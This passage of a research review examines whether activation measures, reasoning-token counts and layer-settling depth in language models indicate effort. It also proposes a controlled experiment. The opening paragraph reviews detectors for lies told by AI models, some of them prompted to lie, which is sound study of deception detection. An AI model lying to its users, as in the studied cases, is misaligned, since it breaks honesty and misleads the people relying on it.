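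Any measure based on activations should also do better than reading the conversation. With no special training, Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether its own conversations contained lies, while smaller models performed close to chance. Some of the prompts told the model to lie, which made those cases easy to identify from the instructions. *How to Catch an AI Liar* describes another detector that doesn't need activations. It classifies the model's answers to a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a suspected lie. The paper reports that this was highly accurate and generalised surprisingly well, although the newer results are a reason to test it on more kinds of lie.

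Lee and colleagues' method for brain scans could be adapted to language models. Researchers would train a detector to separate deceptive answers from honest ones while performing at chance on a control task, such as telling openly requested wrong answers from correct ones. A detector that had learned to recognise negation would fail because it would score above chance on the control task. Researchers would still need to test the detector on types of lie that were not in its training data, including lies the model was not prompted to tell.

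## Causal tests and other measures of effort

A detector trained on hidden states can succeed by picking up information that the model never uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should separate several claims that are easy to confuse. Information is decodable if an observer can recover it from the activations. The model uses that information only if later layers or the output depend on it. Even showing that a component matters does not establish its causal role, meaning the operation it performs.

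Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those regions predicts how people categorise the object. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, yet birds that permanently lose the region soon recover their song, so the immediate failure came partly from disturbing other circuits. Similarly, when a researcher removes an attention head from a language model, later components can partly compensate.

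Most of the evidence on activation totals concerns what can be decoded from them. Apart from experiments such as suppressing high-norm states, there is little evidence about what the model uses and almost none about causal roles.

### Units that respond to harder problems

The brain's multiple-demand network is a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active as tasks get harder, whether the tasks involve memory, mathematics or logic. An equivalent in language models would be an obvious place to look for effort. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues searched for one in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), using a localizer, a brain-imaging method that finds regions by comparing activity in two conditions.

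Researchers gave hard and easy addition and subtraction problems to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They recorded the outputs of every transformer block and used the contrast between hard and easy problems to rank the units. Then they set the top 1% of units to zero and measured how far accuracy fell on mathematics questions. As controls, they did the same with the bottom 1% and with 15 random selections.

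Removing the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any of the three mathematical benchmarks. On MATH, a set of text-only problems, removing the bottom units reduced accuracy significantly more than removing either the top units or random ones.

A second localizer compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units for reasoning about other people's minds. On all three tests of that ability, removing the units chosen with arithmetic reduced performance more than removing the units chosen with the stories.

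These results are a reason not to select units by how much their activation changes. Suppose one unit rises from 1 on easy problems to 6 on hard ones but has almost no influence on the answer, while another stays at 3 on every problem because the model needs it to read digits. Comparing hard and easy problems selects the first unit and misses the second, although removing the second would do far more damage. The bottom of the ranking can also be misleading. If the ranking uses signed differences, the lowest units are those more active on easy problems, and the model may well need them.

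The experiment doesn't show that models lack a multiple-demand network. Setting a unit to zero is a crude intervention, because zero may be far from the unit's usual value, as it is for massive activations. The units were also coordinates of block outputs, which may not mean anything individually. Addition and subtraction are also a narrow sample of demanding tasks. An earlier study used the same approach to find language units, and removing them impaired performance on language tasks. So localizers can find units that a task depends on, but Jamaa and colleagues show that researchers can't assume a given localizer has found them.

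### Finding neurons by their effect

A more direct approach is to select neurons by how much they affect the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, multiply the change in a neuron's activation between two inputs by the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change per unit of activation. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this differs from selecting by activation size.

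| Neuron | Change in activation | Effect on output per unit | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Neuron 1 has the largest change but the smallest effect. The estimate also doesn't depend on a gated neuron's arbitrary scale. If neuron 2's activation becomes ten times as large and its output weights become one tenth as large, its change is 5 and its effect per unit is 0.3, so the product is still 1.5.

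The main test used subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. For each of four sentence structures, Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. They left the selected neurons unchanged and fixed the rest at their average activations. If the right verb's logit is 4 higher than the wrong verb's in the full model, and this gap is 0 with every neuron fixed and 3.8 with only the selected ones free, those neurons account for 95% of the gap.

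With the other neurons fixed at their averages, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons per token were enough to reproduce almost all of the preference. Fixing those 200 instead removed nearly all of it. This is good evidence that the model uses them for agreement, and it means that nearly all the neurons in a network-wide total could vary without affecting this choice. However, the averages probably carried much of the information about sentence structure, so the 200 mainly had to supply whether the subject was singular or plural.

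Their results may also help explain why the localizer failed. They needed about 100 times as many units when they represented the feed-forward block by its output coordinates instead of its neurons. Jamaa and colleagues had also used output coordinates, so they may have used the wrong kind of unit as well as the wrong method for choosing units.

Arora and colleagues went further towards identifying causal roles. They asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with a substantial estimated effect. They then sorted the 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. One would expect this result if the group supplies the state, and it is much more specific evidence than a fall in accuracy.

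Changing any of the six groups except "state" altered the model's top prediction. The evidence for those five is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose a separate multiplier for each one, from −4 to 4. Large or negative multipliers can push neurons outside their usual range, as in Azmain's experiment.

None of this measures effort. Using the number of neurons in a circuit as a measure of effort would make the result depend on the threshold for including neurons, here 0.5% of the total score of the leading answers. The method is more useful for checking a claim about effort, provided the claim specifies which behaviour the effort is supposed to change.

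### Reasoning tokens and human response times

The number of tokens a model writes while reasoning is a more plausible measure of effort than total activation magnitude. A longer chain of thought uses more computation, and at least some of that computation is optional because the model can stop early.

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by Andrea de Varda and colleagues, compared reasoning models' token counts with the time people need for the same problems. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in *The cost of thinking* (2025) that, of the seven kinds of problem used, arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the study's token counts for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correlated with response times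 at 0.57 on average within each kind of problem, and at 0.97 across the averages for the different kinds.

The 0.97 comes from only seven averages, so the 0.57 is more informative. That correlation is impressive for a model not trained to match human timing, but it mainly shows that token counts track difficulty, since problems that take people longer are usually harder. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, found a similar relationship without human timings. Average token use rose roughly exponentially with a question's estimated difficulty.

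*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested whether the match extends to problems whose form gives no clue to their difficulty. In each of 160 items, people chose the better explanation for two events. One item said that Alec worked at a renaissance fair and that "they" had to make something seem part of the act. The better explanation was that his phone rang during a performance. After correcting for text length, the response times of 120 people correlated with the token counts of seven reasoning models at 0.23 to 0.55.

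The correlation was also 0.20 in DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and the difference from DeepSeek-R1's correlation was not statistically significant. Training a model to reason may therefore not be the main source of the match. The measurement is also noisy. Averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, with some randomness in its choice of words, raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

Two systems can find the same problems hard and still respond to the difficulty differently. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) calls recognising which problems are hard "difficulty registration" and responding to that difficulty "deliberation allocation", which is close to the distinction between difficulty and effort. Wang reanalysed de Varda's data on the grid puzzles, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27%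 longer than their failed ones, which suggests that some people failed because they gave up. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones.

Failed traces also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", even at comparable lengths. In a relational-reasoning task, failed traces contained more repetition. A long chain of thought can therefore mean that a model is stuck. However, each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models. Part of the pattern could arise if the models that solve more puzzles also write less. Testing one model repeatedly on the same puzzle would avoid this problem.

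### Long reasoning and effort settings

Much of a long chain of thought may be unnecessary. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested this on formal proofs, which software can check. With full reasoning and one attempt per problem, a model solved 34.8% of MiniF2F problems using about 744,000 tokens. When it skipped the reasoning and made several shorter attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct on 36.4% of them, using about 190,000 tokens. The extra attempts make the comparison of ability uneven, but the comparison of token use is fair when a checker can pick out the correct proof. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the reasoning text barely reduced performance.

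Redundant tokens still count as computation, and perhaps even as effort, just as a person can work hard on something pointless. But because answers can contain redundant tokens, a long answer does not necessarily mean that the question needed a lot of work.

Many reasoning models now have an effort setting, which is the nearest equivalent to asking a volunteer to work harder on the same task. Hu and Wang varied this setting in two GPT-OSS models on six kinds of problem. It hardly changed the number of tokens used on arithmetic, and its effect on the other problems was small compared with the differences between tasks. The correlation between token counts and human response times stayed almost the same, although the statistical tests were inconclusive. Hu and Wang suggest that the setting only limits how long a model may reason, while training determines how it distributes tokens between problems.

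The effort setting matters more in some other models. *Exstill* (2026) reported that raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many tokens. The choice of problems may explain part of the difference, since a model that already solves simple arithmetic gains little from writing more. Gains can shrink at the top of the range. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher settings often shifted more of the cost to reasoning tokens while improving accuracy only slightly.

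### The depth at which predictions settle

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, look for effort within each token instead of counting tokens. They use the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer, then measure its distance from the model's final prediction, from 0 if the two are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. They count a token as settled at the first layer where this distance falls to 0.5 or less.

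If a token settles in roughly the last 15% of layers, they call it a deep-thinking token. In a model with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. A 200-token response with 40 deep-thinking tokens has a deep-thinking ratio of 0.2. In their example, words such as "and" and "is" usually settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. The answer "13" settled earlier when the model repeated it.

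The test of the ratio covered eight model variants and four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, with 25 responses to each question. The responses were sorted into five groups by ratio. The correlation between the groups' ratios and their accuracy averaged 0.687, compared with −0.594 for the number of tokens and 0.605 for the best measure of confidence, but individual results ranged from −0.66 to 0.98. Each correlation was calculated from only five averages, so some high values are to be expected even if the ratio is a weak predictor of whether a single response is correct.

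The ratio may be useful for choosing which responses to count in a vote. Of 48 responses to each question, the researchers kept the 24 with the highest ratios in their first 50 tokens, then took a majority vote. GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7% on AIME 2025 this way, using about half the tokens needed for a vote among all 48. The paper gives the score for the full vote as 92.7% in one table and 90.0% in another. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the saving in tokens is better established than the gain in accuracy.

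It is much less clear that the ratio measures effort. Chen and colleagues prefer it to token counts because it correlates positively with accuracy, while token counts correlate negatively. But a good measure of effort could easily correlate negatively with accuracy across questions. Students spend longer on the exam questions they find hardest and get more of them wrong, yet time spent is still a reasonable sign of effort. Late settling could also have other causes, such as the many wrong answers a model could choose from when lying in Dombrowski and Corlouer's study.

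There is also little sign that models use more of their depth on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that models used extra depth to combine intermediate results on questions with more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models underuse part of their depth across different sizes, training methods and task demands. Single tokens can still settle late, since even an easy problem contains some tokens that are hard to predict. The 2025 paper also says that measures of effective depth need better validation, so the lack of an effect could be partly due to the measures.

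### Difficulty decoded from hidden states

A hidden state can contain information about difficulty even if its length doesn't. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this information to choose a few representative questions from a large benchmark. They took the last layer's hidden state at the end of each answer from ten models, and trained a network to compress these states into 32 numbers that predict whether the answer is correct. On new questions, the predictions reached an AUROC of up to about 0.9. On the 6,511-question benchmark BBH, the compressed states' positions along their direction of greatest variation correlated with difficulty at about 0.46.

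The researchers scaled each question's average vector to length 1 before grouping the questions, so the grouping depended only on direction. With 20 questions from GSM8K, their method's ranking of other models had a correlation of 0.87 with the full benchmark's ranking, compared with 0.82 for 20 random questions. Estimating difficulty from activations may therefore not require their magnitude.

This decoder doesn't measure effort either. The result shows only that difficulty can be decoded from the hidden state, which is to be expected because the researchers trained the decoder to predict correctness. They also took the hidden state at the end of the answer, when it could reflect the answer's wording or the model's uncertainty about it.

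Researchers could test whether a model uses this information by finding the direction associated with difficulty in its hidden state before it starts reasoning, then shifting the hidden state for an easy problem along that direction. If the model reasoned for longer, and an equally large shift in another direction did not lengthen its reasoning, the information would probably help control how long it reasons. If nothing changed, the model might represent difficulty without using it to control reasoning length, or another part of the network might compensate for the shift.

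### Testing whether a model tries harder

Seating puzzles would be a good way to test the claim that a model tries harder on type B problems than on type A when the evidence is a higher activation measure on B. Each puzzle has an A version and a B version, with the same five clues and a different name in the question. One clue directly answers version A, while version B requires the model to combine all five. The names should each be one token long and swap roles between puzzles, so that the prompts match in length and wording.

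Testing whether activation magnitude tracks effort first requires **an independent definition of effort**. Effort could be defined as reasoning that the model needs for its answer but can withhold. To measure it, a researcher could interrupt the model after every 20 reasoning tokens, ask for an answer, and record when that answer stops changing. This excludes redundant tokens at the end. Suppose the answer stops changing after 40 tokens on task A and 300 on task B at a high effort setting, and after 35 and 120 at a low one. If accuracy on B also falls at the low setting, the model is withholding reasoning on B.

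Accuracy at the high setting should be about equal on A and B, for example 95% on both, so that more mistakes on B can't explain a higher activation measure there. The researcher can then take the activation measure at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The next table gives invented results.

| | Low effort setting | High effort setting |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10.0 | 10.5 |
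| Version B | 11.0 | 13.5 |

If the setting reaches the model as extra words in its prompt, version A helps correct for the effect of those words, because the setting hardly changes how much the model reasons on A. The measure rises by 0.5 on A and by 2.5 on B, so subtracting the rise on A leaves a rise of 2 that accompanies the additional reasoning. Comparing A and B only at the high setting would have given a difference of 3, but 1 of that was already present at the low setting.

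The result should also hold under changes to the weights that leave the model's predictions the same. To test this, the researcher can rescale the gated neurons by random factors, rotate the residual stream, and repeat the measurement. If the rise on B disappears or changes sign, it depended on arbitrary features of the weights. A plain sum of neuron activations could fail this check, while a block output's norm divided by the stream's norm would pass.

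A rival explanation needs its own prediction. Unfamiliarity is a plausible rival here, as it was for the sparser states on hard problems. To test it, the researcher could replace the names in version A with rare single-token words and confirm that the model still uses only about 40 tokens of reasoning. The measure should stay near 10.5 if it reflects effort, but rise, perhaps to the level of version B, if it reflects unfamiliarity. A rise to 13 would seriously weaken the effort claim, however clear the original difference was.

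So far the test shows only that the measure correlates with effort. An intervention can show whether the model uses the underlying activity. The researcher uses half of the puzzles to find the neurons that contribute most to the extra rise on B. They then run version B of the other half at the high setting, but fix those neurons at their average values from the low setting. If the neurons help sustain the reasoning, the model should stop sooner and make more mistakes on B, with little change on A or on a simple copying task.

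The control changes an equal number of other neurons in the same layers, altering the residual stream's length and direction as much as the main intervention does. If the main intervention cuts the necessary reasoning on B from 300 tokens to 170 and the control cuts it only to 290, the size of the disturbance can't explain the difference. If both cut it to 170, the size of the disturbance can probably explain the reduction. If neither has any effect, the neurons may be irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for them.

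Even a clear effect would not show what the neurons cause. They might extend useful work, or they might just lower the model's confidence in its answer. Raising their activity on version A would help distinguish these possibilities, because a less confident model should repeat or recheck the one clue it needs, while a model doing more useful work should start to combine the other clues.

The last step is to repeat the experiment on a model from another family, with the measure, the relative depth of the layer and the predicted direction all fixed in advance. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two separate groups of prompts requires about 175 prompts per group, and the comparison of two differences used here may need more. The second model won't have the same neurons, but Hu and colleagues point out that the overall algorithm can stay similar across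 models while the components that carry it out change. The replication has to show the extra rise on B, no extra rise when only the names are unusual, and shorter reasoning after the intervention.
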